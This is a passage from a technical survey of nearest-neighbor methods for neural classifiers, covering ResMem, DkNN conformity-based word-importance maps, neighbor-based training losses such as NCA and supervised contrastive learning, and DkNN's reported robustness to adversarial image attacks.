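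A system can also use the neighbors to change the prediction. Always following the neighbor vote does not improve accuracy if the vote and the softmax are equally accurate, because the vote then introduces as many errors as it corrects. A useful combination has to give the neighbors more influence where they are more reliable.

One approach, which Khandelwal and colleagues used for language models, takes a weighted average of the network's probabilities and the neighbors' label shares. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, store the network's errors instead of the labels. For each training example, they subtract the softmax probabilities from the correct answer, written as 1 for the true label and 0 for the others:

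$$r_i = \text{onehot}(y_i) - \text{softmax}(f(x_i)/T)$$

Here $T$ is a temperature. For a new input, they average the errors of the $k$ nearest examples, giving closer ones more weight, and add the result to the new input's softmax probabilities. Suppose the network leans toward "poppy" for a photograph of a rose, and its three nearest neighbors are two roses that the network also took for poppies and one poppy that it classified correctly:

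| | Rose | Poppy | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average error of the neighbors | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The prediction changes to "rose". The sums always total 1, but individual sums can be negative, so they are not probabilities and cannot serve directly as confidence.

If a network fits every training example perfectly, all the stored errors are zero and the neighbors have no effect. The method is therefore meant for networks too small for their data. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-8 with 68,000 weights from 56.46% to 59.66%. It corrected 5.89% of the test predictions and turned 2.70% from right to wrong. The neighbor search added 4.8 milliseconds to the network's 15.9. The total was still less than the 26.2 milliseconds the next larger network needs, though that network was more accurate.

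Yang and colleagues also tested two language models on predicting the next word or word fragment, searching 1.6 billion stored positions in web text for neighbors. Using neighbors raised accuracy from 38.01% to 40.87% for T5-small and from 44.8% to 45.6% for T5-large. For T5-small, it corrected 5.37% of the predictions and made 2.44% wrong that had been right. These models had only general training, but Vellore and Jha also found that the smallest model gained most from neighbors when they tested language models trained to classify text.

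Rajani and colleagues' rule consults the neighbors only when softmax confidence is low, which limits both the harm and the benefit the neighbors can bring. If a tenth of the inputs fall below the threshold, and the neighbor vote is correct on 66% of those against 60% for the softmax head, overall accuracy rises by 0.6 points.

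## Word importance from neighbor support in text classifiers

Neighbors can also help show which words in a text a prediction depends on. The usual display is a saliency map, which colors each word by its estimated importance for the predicted label. Most maps estimate importance from softmax confidence, but Wallace and colleagues used a count of neighbors instead.

### Leave-one-out importance

The simplest estimate removes one word at a time and runs the classifier again. If $f(y \mid x)$ is the confidence in the predicted label $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{-j}$ is the text without word $j$, the importance of the word is the fall in confidence:

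$$g(w_j \mid x, y) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-j})$$

If removing "superb" from a review lowers the confidence that the review is positive from 0.95 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.35. A word has negative importance if removing it raises the confidence. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library, calls methods that change the input perturbation-based and the other large family gradient-based. Wallace and colleagues' gradient baseline multiplies each word's embedding (the vector representing it) by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that embedding. This approximates the effect of removing each word, with a single pass through the network for all the words.

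Leave-one-out assumes that confidence falls when the text loses information the prediction needs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that it often doesn't. They repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One reading-comprehension question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", yet the model still answered correctly and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened reading-comprehension questions averaged 2.3 words. People scored 32 out of 100 on them, compared with 81 on the originals.

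Importance values were also unstable. In another question, deleting one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues tested models from 2017, before transformers became standard for these tasks.

### The fall in conformity

The conformity score is the share of an input's neighbors, pooled over layers, that belong to the predicted class. Wallace and colleagues count the network's predicted labels for the stored examples, not the recorded ones. With $l$ layers and $k$ neighbors per layer:

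$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{kl}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{\,i \in N_k^{\lambda}(x) : \hat{y}_i = y\,\}\right|$$

Conformity leave-one-out uses $c$ in place of $f$ in the importance formula. Suppose a network with 5 layers and $k=75$ classifies "a dull script saved by superb acting" as positive. The text has 375 neighbors in total:

| Word removed | Neighbors labeled positive | Conformity | Importance of the word |
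|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 0.987 | – |
| superb | 150 | 0.400 | 0.59 |
| script | 368 | 0.981 | 0.01 |
| dull | 375 | 1.000 | −0.01 |

Without "superb", the neighbor vote is 225 to 150 for "negative". Removing "script" hardly changes which training texts are nearby, so that word's importance is close to zero.

Wallace and colleagues used this setting for a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and also tested a convolutional network. In ten comparisons across five tasks, DkNN's accuracy was always within 0.4 points of softmax's, although it was lower in seven. On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, the gap was 0.2 points. The votes for the SNLI network come from only the two layers before the output, so a text has 150 neighbors instead of 375. The neighbor vote is most likely to repeat the softmax decision in those layers.

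### Fewer highlights and a misleading adverb

Wallace and colleagues compared the maps on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They divided each word's importance by the total for the sentence and counted a word as highlighted if its share passed 0.05. The average sentence had 20.23 words, of which conformity leave-one-out highlighted 3.65, the gradient method 5.32, and leave-one-out with softmax confidence 5.79.

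These counts measure how concentrated the maps are, not whether they highlight the right words. A method that gave all the importance to one random word in each sentence would score best. Conformity also tends to produce concentrated maps because deleting a word often leaves the neighbors' labels unchanged but nearly always changes softmax confidence a little.

Another test used the word "terribly", which is negative in most contexts but intensifies praise in phrases like "terribly charismatic". Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews that contained "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting texts from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with confidence and 1.1 with gradients, so the two baselines nearly always treated it as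 the most negative word, or close to it.

### Known artifacts in SNLI

Each SNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the network judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in the hypothesis predict the label because of how people wrote the examples. For instance, "nobody" is common in contradictions. Wallace and colleagues took 15 such artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues had identified in 2018 and measured how highly each map ranked them, where rank 1 is the most important word in the text.

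| Label | Artifact | Average rank, conformity | Average rank, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Entailment | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Neutral | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Neutral | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| Contradiction | cat | 1.42 | 3.62 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 artifacts higher than confidence did, and the two tied on "nobody". In one example, the network wrongly predicted that "a man is wearing a black shirt" follows from a premise about a man in a blue shirt. The conformity map assigned most of the importance to "wearing" rather than the color, which suggests why the network made the mistake.

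### Calibration and redundant texts

Wallace and colleagues found that calibrating the scores did not improve the maps. They tried temperature scaling on the softmax confidence and, separately, converted conformity into conformal p-values as Papernot and McDaniel do.

SST has two classes, so temperature scaling never reorders confidences and can't change how words rank by importance. It can spread importance more evenly across them, though. Suppose the gap between the two class scores is 4, and it falls to 3 without one word and to 1 without another. The first word has 10% of the two words' combined importance, and at a temperature of 2 its share rises to 20%. Conformal p-values can't reverse the order of two words either, because a higher conformity score never gets a lower p-value.

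Conformity leave-one-out can also fail to find any important words. If a review praises a film in four different ways, the neighbors may all still be positive after any one of them is removed. Wallace and colleagues describe their method as more precise than confidence-based ones but slightly more likely to miss words. Finding a group of words that is enough to determine the prediction would avoid this problem. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) studies such formal explanations for ordinary nearest-neighbor classifiers, though not for transformers.

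The method also requires a representation of the same size for every text, so Wallace and colleagues use a recurrent layer's final state or the largest values across word positions. The method does not suit tasks such as translation, where the output is a sequence of predictions. On SST and SNLI, they found no neighboring training examples that a person could interpret as explanations, so the word maps may be useful even where the neighbors used to compute them are not.

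### Faithful and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment or human-provided labels, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

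Most of the evidence for conformity leave-one-out concerns plausibility. In the "terribly" test, a map scores well if it treats the word as a human reader would. But a rank of 1.68 for confidence means that removing "terribly" usually raised the network's confidence in the positive label more than removing almost any other word did, so the softmax head did respond to it as a negative word. The conformity map mostly leaves out this response, which a developer looking for the network's mistakes would want to see.

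The same conflict appears in a question from Feng and colleagues' study, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model rated "Broncos" as the least important word, even though the question can't be answered without it. Feng and colleagues attribute this rating to the model, not to the importance method. A map that highlighted "Broncos" would look better to a reader but would hide the model's defect.

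The artifact test is stronger evidence, because artifacts are words that people would not want the network to use. But Gururangan and colleagues found them from dataset statistics, which can't show that a particular network relies on them. It is also circular to judge a map better because it ranks artifacts higher and then use that map as evidence that the network uses artifacts.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations written by language models. However, the sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged the plausibility.

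If a system classifies by neighbor vote, a fall in conformity directly measures a loss of support for its decision. But if it classifies with the softmax head and uses neighbors only for the word-importance map, the map describes a different decision rule, which can give a different label for the same text.

### Texts with a word missing

Removing a word can produce a text unlike any in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the resulting importance values partly reflect chance factors in training. For example, a developer might train a network to classify single words as positive or negative, then explain its predictions by replacing each word with a placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in training, the output for it depends largely on the network's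 random starting weights, and every importance value is measured against that output.

To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from texts given to BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer language models. The method of removal affected accuracy. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting the words left accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than hiding them from the attention mechanism. They then trained models on ordinary texts together with copies that had most of their words removed. This improved accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points.

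Wallace and colleagues remove words from texts, but their networks were trained only on complete texts. They expect conformity to handle unusual inputs better than confidence does, because it requires agreement with the training data at every layer. But a shortened text always has 75 nearest neighbors at each layer, and conformity ignores how far away they are. A fall in conformity from 370 to 150 could mean that the network needed the missing word, or that the shortened text's representation is far from those of the training texts. This problem is probably smaller than in Hase and colleagues' tests, because removing one word from a 20-word sentence removes only 5% of it. Wallace and colleagues don't report whether conformity falls on texts as short as the single word "did".

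### Planted shortcuts

We can test faithfulness without human judgment if we know in advance which words the model uses. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to some training texts and let these words determine the label. The trained networks correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted words, while networks trained on the original data were right only half the time, which is chance level. The networks trained with planted words must therefore rely on them, and a faithful map should rank those words highest.

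Wallace and colleagues' gradient baseline multiplies the gradient by the embedding. In this test, on an LSTM similar to theirs, it ranked a single planted word first every time. When the label depended on two planted words together, the share of them ranked in the top two fell to between 0.35 and 0.92. The test doesn't penalize a method for also highlighting irrelevant words, so these results don't contradict Wallace and colleagues' finding that conformity maps are more concentrated.

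On BERT, however, the same method never scored above 0.59, while the length of the gradient vector alone scored 0.99 or more in seven of nine settings. An importance method's results on a BiLSTM are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a transformer. Bastings and colleagues did not test any neighbor-based method, but their procedure would be well suited to testing conformity leave-one-out.

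### Neighbor explanations for BERT and RoBERTa

Rajani and colleagues applied nearest-neighbor search to BERT and RoBERTa, using only the last layer. They looked for patterns among the neighbors of misclassified SNLI examples, then checked each pattern on the input with LIME, which removes random words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. One premise described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction. The nearest training examples were contradictions that mentioned colors, and LIME also gave the color words high importance.

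To correct such patterns, other researchers had added examples that people had edited just enough to change the label. Rajani and colleagues found that training on these examples introduced a new artifact. The word "not" occurred in about 37% of the original training data and 60% of the extended data, and BERT's accuracy on entailment examples with negation fell by 10%.

They also tested whether the retrieved examples matter to the network by removing the 10% of 1,666 training examples that appeared most often as neighbors and retraining BERT from scratch. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples. This shows that frequently retrieved examples are useful for training in general, but not that the neighbors of a particular text caused its prediction. Testing that would require removing those neighbors and checking the prediction for that text.

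Neighbors were also useful for finding wrong labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10% of the training examples, then flagged a validation text's neighbor whenever the neighbor's label differed from BERT's prediction for that text. This found 73% of the wrong labels, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabeled. Using neighbors for low-confidence predictions raised accuracy by only 0 to 3.5 points in eight comparisons.

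Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, highlight words in the neighbors instead of the input. They began with a shortcut they could verify, the numerical ratings in some film reviews. Replacing a rating such as 8/10 with its opposite changed BERT's prediction for 34% of the test reviews. They then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five words each method ranked highest. This happened for 64% of the reviews with gradients on the review itself, 84% with gradients on the words of the most and least similar training reviews, and 99% with a linear classifier trained to tell those two groups apart by their words.

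The results still depended heavily on the importance method. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several versions of the text, reached 78% on the review itself but only 53% on the training reviews. The experiment used only 100 test reviews, all with ratings, so it shows that the method can recover a shortcut if the developer has collected texts that contain it.

Recent attribution methods for transformers mostly use signals other than neighbor support. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) groups them by whether they rely on attention scores, on relevance passed backward through the layers, or on activations. Like Wallace and colleagues before them, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) criticize existing methods for giving many words a small amount of importance. Their paper, *What You Read is What You Classify*, trains a second network to hide the parts of the text that are irrelevant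 to the classification. Conformity leave-one-out appears to have had little testing on transformers, so it is unclear whether its maps would also be more concentrated there.

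## Training representations for neighbor-based classification

DWAC's training loss belongs to a family of losses that goes back to 2004. These losses differ in how tightly they pack each class, which affects both the accuracy of the vote and how much a user can learn from the examples the system shows.

### Neighborhood components analysis

The number of errors a nearest-neighbor classifier makes is a poor training objective because gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. A tiny change to the representation usually leaves every list of neighbors the same, so the error count stays constant, but a tiny change that swaps two neighbors can make the count jump.

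In *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, Goldberger, Hinton and colleagues (2004) replace the fixed list of neighbors with a random choice. Each training example $i$ picks one other example $j$ and takes its label. Closer examples are more likely picks:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\|Ax_i - Ax_j\|^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\|Ax_i - Ax_k\|^2)}, \qquad p_i = \sum_{j:\,y_j=y_i} p_{ij}$$

The matrix $A$ transforms the inputs before the method measures distances, and $p_i$ is the probability that example $i$ picks a neighbor of its own class. Training adjusts $A$ to maximize the sum of all the $p_i$, which is the expected number of correctly classified training examples. Training can instead maximize the sum of $\log p_i$, which maximizes the probability of classifying the whole training set without error. Goldberger and colleagues found that the two objectives gave very similar results.

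One of their test datasets combines the two difficulties that distinguish neighbor probes from linear probes. Each example has three numbers, two of which place the five classes on concentric rings that no straight line can separate, while the third is random noise. The learned matrix dropped the noise and kept the rings.

A matrix can only stretch, rotate and flatten the input space. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*, replaced the matrix with a neural network that turns an MNIST digit into 30 numbers. A vote of the three nearest neighbors then misclassified 1.00% of the test digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.6% for a neural network trained in the ordinary way from random weights. The comparison with the ordinary network overstates the effect of the neighbor objective, because Salakhutdinov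 and Hinton first pretrained their layers without labels.

With a deep network, maximizing the sum of the $p_i$ worked slightly better than maximizing the sum of their logarithms. Salakhutdinov and Hinton suspect this is because of outliers. If training raises $p_i$ from 0.001 to 0.01 for a mislabeled digit, the sum of the $p_i$ grows by 0.009 but the sum of logarithms grows by 2.3, so training with logarithms puts much more weight on fitting the wrong label. Most later methods have still used the logarithm.

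### The soft nearest neighbor loss

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, use the logarithmic version on a batch of $b$ examples and add a temperature $T$:

$$l_{sn} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T)}$$

Here $x_i$ can be the raw input or its representation at any layer. The temperature determines how far the comparison reaches. Suppose a photograph of a cat has three neighbors, of which the nearest is a dog:

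| Neighbor | Squared distance | Weight, T = 0.25 | Weight, T = 1 | Weight, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.951 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 0.905 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 0.819 |
| Cats' share of the weight | | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Loss | | 2.11 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

At $T=0.25$, the dog has nearly all the weight and the loss is high, much as if the classifier used only the nearest neighbor. At $T=10$, the three neighbors count almost equally, so the cats together get about twice the dog's weight. Each time they compute the loss, Frosst and colleagues use gradient descent to look for the temperature that minimizes it.

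### Why the DWAC loss is the same loss

For each example $j$ in a minibatch, the loss that Card and colleagues use is $-\log\hat{P}(y_j\mid x_j)$, where $\hat{P}$ is the same-label share of the weight $\exp(-\|h_j-h_i\|^2)$. Writing out that share and averaging over the $B$ examples gives:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log\frac{\sum_{i\neq j,\;y_i=y_j}\exp(-\|h_j-h_i\|^2)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\exp(-\|h_j-h_i\|^2)}$$

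This is the soft nearest neighbor loss at temperature 1, applied to the last layer. For any other bandwidth $\sigma$, the temperature is $2\sigma$. The DWAC loss for the cat photograph would therefore be 0.79. The DWAC loss is also the logarithmic objective of neighborhood components analysis, with a network in place of the matrix and a minibatch in place of the whole training set.

In DWAC, the loss is the only training signal, and the weights also produce the predictions. Frosst and colleagues keep the softmax head and apply the loss to the hidden layers as an additional term.

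### Comparing each image with the whole training set

Salakhutdinov and Hinton compared images within groups of 5,000 instead of comparing each example with the whole training set, which Card and colleagues later avoided too. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a group of that size would contain only about five images per class.

A memory bank, a store of one vector for every training image, avoids recomputing the whole set. Wu, Efros and Yu (2018), in *Improving Generalization via Scalable Neighborhood Component Analysis*, train with one as follows:

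1. Run the current image through the network to get a vector of 128 numbers, rescaled to length 1.
2. Compare it with the stored vectors of all the other training images and compute the loss.
3. Update the network using only the current image's vector, as if the stored vectors were fixed.
4. Replace the image's stored vector with a weighted average of the old one and the new one.

A stored vector can be out of date by a full pass through the training set, but the method still works as long as the network changes slowly. For a million images and batches of 256, the bank of stored vectors takes 0.5 gigabytes and the whole calculation takes 6.5 gigabytes. The calculation adds about 30% to the training time. Wu and colleagues estimate that their implementation could not handle ten times as many images without sampling the neighbors.

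The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each method classified correctly. The votes use 30 neighbors, and closer ones count for more.

| Network | Softmax head | Vote, network trained with softmax | Vote, network trained on neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.64 | 68.41 | 70.58 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.27 | 72.32 | 74.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.01 | 75.09 | 76.67 |

Training on neighbors improved the result from about one percentage point below the baseline to about one point above it. With a single neighbor, the gain over the softmax-trained ResNet-50 was larger, at 74.34% against 71.35%. The neighbor-trained vectors are also shorter, with 128 numbers instead of 2,048.

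Wu and colleagues report that their predictions differ from the softmax model's on 15% of the validation images, and they take this as a sign that the representations differ significantly. They don't report how often two softmax networks with different starting weights disagree, so some of the 15% may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The representation also transferred fairly well to new classes. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on 64 classes, then gave it five labeled images for each of 20 new classes. It classified 36.0% of further images correctly, compared with 28.9% for the best of the other small networks with a reported score. With only five new classes, it scored 64.1%, below the 68.2% scored by prototypical networks, which compare an image with the average of each class.

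*Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) objects that the memory bank adds non-trivial overhead, and proposes a related loss that does not need one. This overhead matters less for a neighbor-based classifier, which must store a vector for each training image anyway to make predictions.

### Supervised contrastive learning

Contrastive learning pulls the representations of matching examples together and pushes those of other examples apart. Without labels, the matching pair is usually two altered copies of one image. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extend this to labeled data by treating all images of a class as matches. For image $i$, with the set $P(i)$ of other images in the batch that share its label, the loss is:

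$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The vectors $z$ have length 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. For unit vectors, a higher dot product means a shorter distance, so the fractions are neighbor probabilities like $p_{ij}$.

Supervised contrastive learning differs from the soft nearest neighbor loss mainly in where it takes the logarithm, as the formulas in *Supervised Stochastic Neighbor Embedding Using Contrastive Learning* (2023) show. The soft nearest neighbor loss adds up the probabilities of all same-class examples and then takes the logarithm, while supervised contrastive learning takes the logarithm of each probability and then averages.

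This changes what the network has to achieve. Suppose that training moves the photograph's three neighbors, with distances already divided by the temperature:

| | Squared distances of the two cats | Squared distance of the dog | Soft nearest neighbor loss | Supervised contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.60 |
| After | 0.1 and 6 | 5 | 0.01 | 2.96 |

The photograph's nearest neighbor is now a cat, and the dog is far away. The soft nearest neighbor loss is close to zero because one nearby cat is enough. The supervised contrastive loss, which is low only when the photograph is close to every cat, has nearly doubled because the other cat is now far away.

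Khosla and colleagues tested both positions of the logarithm on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Averaging the logarithms gave an accuracy of 78.7%, and taking the logarithm of the sum gave 67.4%. They propose that averaging gives all same-class images in a batch equal influence, which reduces the bias from whichever ones happen to be there. Wu and colleagues reached 76.67% with the logarithm of the sum, so that form may do much better than 67.4% when each image is compared with the entire training set and not just a batch, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

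Khosla and colleagues reached 81.4% with a ResNet-200, 0.8 points above the best reported result for that architecture. *SINCERE* (2023) notes that such benchmark results are the main justification for the loss.

None of these accuracies comes from a neighbor vote. Khosla and colleagues compute the loss on the 128-dimensional output of a small extra network, discard that network after training, and fit a linear classifier to the layer below it. The representation can still help methods that use neighbors. Sun and colleagues detect out-of-distribution images by the distance to the $k$-th neighbor, and their detector improved considerably after this kind of contrastive training.

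### Mixing the classes in hidden layers

Frosst and colleagues found that DkNN gave better results when training raised the soft nearest neighbor loss in the hidden layers than when it lowered the loss at every layer. This is surprising because a low loss means that neighbors share a label.

Frosst and colleagues call the degree to which classes mix in a representation its entanglement, and they first measured it during ordinary training. In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, entanglement fell sharply at the start, then rose again in every layer except the block's output layer. They infer that the earlier layers learn features that several classes share.

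They then trained networks to minimize the usual softmax loss while increasing entanglement in all the hidden layers:

$$\text{loss} = \text{softmax loss} + \alpha\sum_{\text{hidden layers}} l_{sn}, \qquad \alpha<0$$

Because $\alpha$ is negative, the total loss is lower when neighbors have different labels. The softmax loss still forces the network to separate the classes by the final layer.

Average accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion MNIST, and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the best run improved from 87.63% to 88.81%. The published SVHN averages are probably a misprint, because they are higher than the best runs and match the CIFAR-10 averages. These gains are small for networks with no other protection against overfitting. On SVHN, the mixed network also began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the ordinary one.

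Tight class clusters are a problem for DkNN because even an unusual input can get strong support. For example, a collapsed digit classifier can label the letter B as an 8 with strong support from its neighbors. In a mixed network, clusters form around other similarities, perhaps slant or stroke thickness, and the members of a class spread out. Frosst and colleagues argue that unusual inputs then lie apart from ordinary ones and have fewer neighbors from the predicted class.

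To test this, they altered images from MNIST, Fashion MNIST and SVHN by increasing amounts to cause errors and plotted average DkNN credibility against accuracy. Credibility and accuracy fell together more consistently in networks trained to mix classes. They also maximized the triplet loss on MNIST, which mixes classes too, but this did not improve the credibility scores. In a two-dimensional test, maximizing the triplet loss squeezed the points onto a circle, while maximizing the soft nearest neighbor loss spread them out. This fits the idea that spread matters as well as mixing.

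This evidence has important gaps. Frosst and colleagues plot their results but don't report what share of unusual images a credibility threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They treat 100% credibility for correct predictions and 0% for wrong ones as ideal, but even a perfect classifier has low credibility on some ordinary inputs. For images from a different dataset, such as CIFAR-10 pictures given to a house-number classifier, they show only a two-dimensional map of the network's outputs. The CIFAR-10 pictures form their own cluster on the mixed network's map, but such maps can distort distances, and these maps were not produced by DkNN.

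Sitawarin and Wagner later tried both signs of $\alpha$ on MNIST and found that a positive value, which separates the classes, worked best for their defense. They measured how well a single-layer vote resists attack, so the result does not directly contradict Frosst and colleagues, but it suggests that the benefit of mixing classes depends on what the representation is used for.

### When the neighbors become interchangeable

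A loss that pulls each class toward a single point helps the vote but makes the training examples shown to support a prediction less informative. Under complete neural collapse, the vote is unanimous and all training examples of a class have the same weight. If a digit classifier displayed five training images to support an "8", rounding errors or storage order would determine which five, and the user would learn nothing from them beyond the label.

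The supervised contrastive loss pushes the representations of same-class images toward a single point. The neighbor probabilities of an image's same-class examples add up to at most 1, and the average of their logarithms is highest when they are all equal, so the loss is lowest when all images in a class are equally similar to each other. In 128 dimensions, at most 129 different points can all be equally far apart. An ordinary ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so they could all be equally similar only if their representations coincided. Real networks stop short of this, partly because images of other classes always receive some of the probability.

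The soft nearest neighbor loss does not require all examples of a class to gather at one point, because an example needs only one or a few close neighbors of its own class. Frosst and colleagues showed this with points in a plane, where each class started as two separate groups. Minimizing the loss separated the classes but left both groups of each class in place. *σ²R Loss* (2020) also notes that the loss may leave a class spread over more than one point.

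Wu and colleagues measured how well learned representations preserve differences within a class. They trained networks only on broad categories, then used a neighbor vote to assign narrower labels not used in training. In CIFAR-100, the 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Labels in the vote | Trained with softmax | Trained on neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
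| CIFAR-100 | 20 groups, as in training | 81.53 | 81.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes | 54.17 | 62.32 |
| ImageNet | 127 groups, as in training | 81.48 | 81.62 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes | 48.07 | 52.75 |

If each of the 20 CIFAR-100 groups had collapsed to a single point, a neighbor vote would amount to a guess among the group's five classes and would be right about 16% of the time. Both networks did far better, so the nearest neighbors still carried information about the class within a group. The network trained on neighbors kept more of this information, although it was no more accurate on the training task. Accuracy on that task is therefore a poor guide to how informative the nearest examples are.

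The softmax network's representations contained some of the missing detail, but the distances between them did not reflect it. A linear classifier fitted to these representations reached 58.66% accuracy on the 100 CIFAR classes, compared with 54.17% for the neighbor vote. A plain vote in the neighbor-trained network was still more accurate, at 62.32%.

The neighbor-trained ImageNet network also drew on only part of each class. For most images, about 100 to 500 neighbors accounted for most of the weight, well under the size of a class. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that subcategories form by themselves. In one of their examples, the network matched birds hovering over water with each other.

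Salakhutdinov and Hinton kept such detail without letting it affect the vote. They gave each digit a code of 50 numbers and applied the neighbor objective only to the first 30. They also trained the network to reconstruct the image from all 50, so the other 20 could record slant, size and stroke thickness. A three-neighbor vote using the first 30 numbers misclassified 0.97% of test digits, slightly fewer than before. Changing one of the last 20 numbers altered the look of the reconstructed digit but not its class.

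A classifier could use the first 30 numbers to choose the label and all 50 to choose which training examples to show. Given a new eight, the user would then see eights written like it instead of an arbitrary selection. Salakhutdinov and Hinton did not test this use. The examples would illustrate the decision more than explain it, because the last 20 numbers do not affect the vote.

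## Whether adversarial inputs can change the neighbor evidence

Papernot and McDaniel also proposed DkNN as a defense against attackers who alter inputs to mislead the network. They argued that the neighbor votes would reveal such changes.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that a classifier mislabels because an attacker has added a change $\delta$ to the original image $x$, with $\|\delta\|$ below some small limit $\varepsilon$. People usually don't notice the change.

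Researchers measure the size of an adversarial change in two main ways. A pixel limit caps the change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The length of the change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.2 stays within a pixel limit of 0.2 and produces a change of length 5.6. Turning one black pixel white produces a change of length 1 but requires a pixel limit of 1.

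Softmax confidence is a poor indicator of adversarial inputs, because networks often assign higher confidence to the wrong label for an adversarial example than to the right label for the original.

### The argument for detection

The case for DkNN as a defense has five steps:

1. The altered image still belongs to its true class, because a person would label it as before.
2. If the network mislabels it, at least one layer must have moved it away from that class.
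3. In the layers before that point, its nearest training examples still come from the true class.
4. Early and late neighbors therefore disagree, which lowers the image's credibility.
5. An attacker can avoid this only by matching the wrong class at every layer. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges, so matching them requires changing what the image shows.

The first two steps are nearly true by definition. The other three are claims about how networks behave, and step 4 also depends on DkNN's scoring rule, which ignores the order of the layers.

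### The 2018 results

Papernot and McDaniel altered test images with three standard attacks on the softmax network and then gave the altered images to DkNN. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in one step, and the basic iterative method uses many small steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Attack | Softmax network | DkNN |
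|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One-step | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| MNIST | Iterative | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7 | 94.4 |
| SVHN | One-step | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | Iterative | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB | One-step | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| GTSRB | Iterative | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0 | 74.5 |

DkNN was more accurate than the network in all nine tests, but its accuracy varied greatly with the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack changes an image just enough to fool the softmax head, so many of the image's neighbors still have the true label. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the iterative attack adds some features of the wrong class, which would mislead the neighbor vote too. All of these attacks targeted the softmax head, so the table shows how well images designed to fool that classifier also fool DkNN. DkNN correctly classified fewer than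 18% of the images from the iterative attack.

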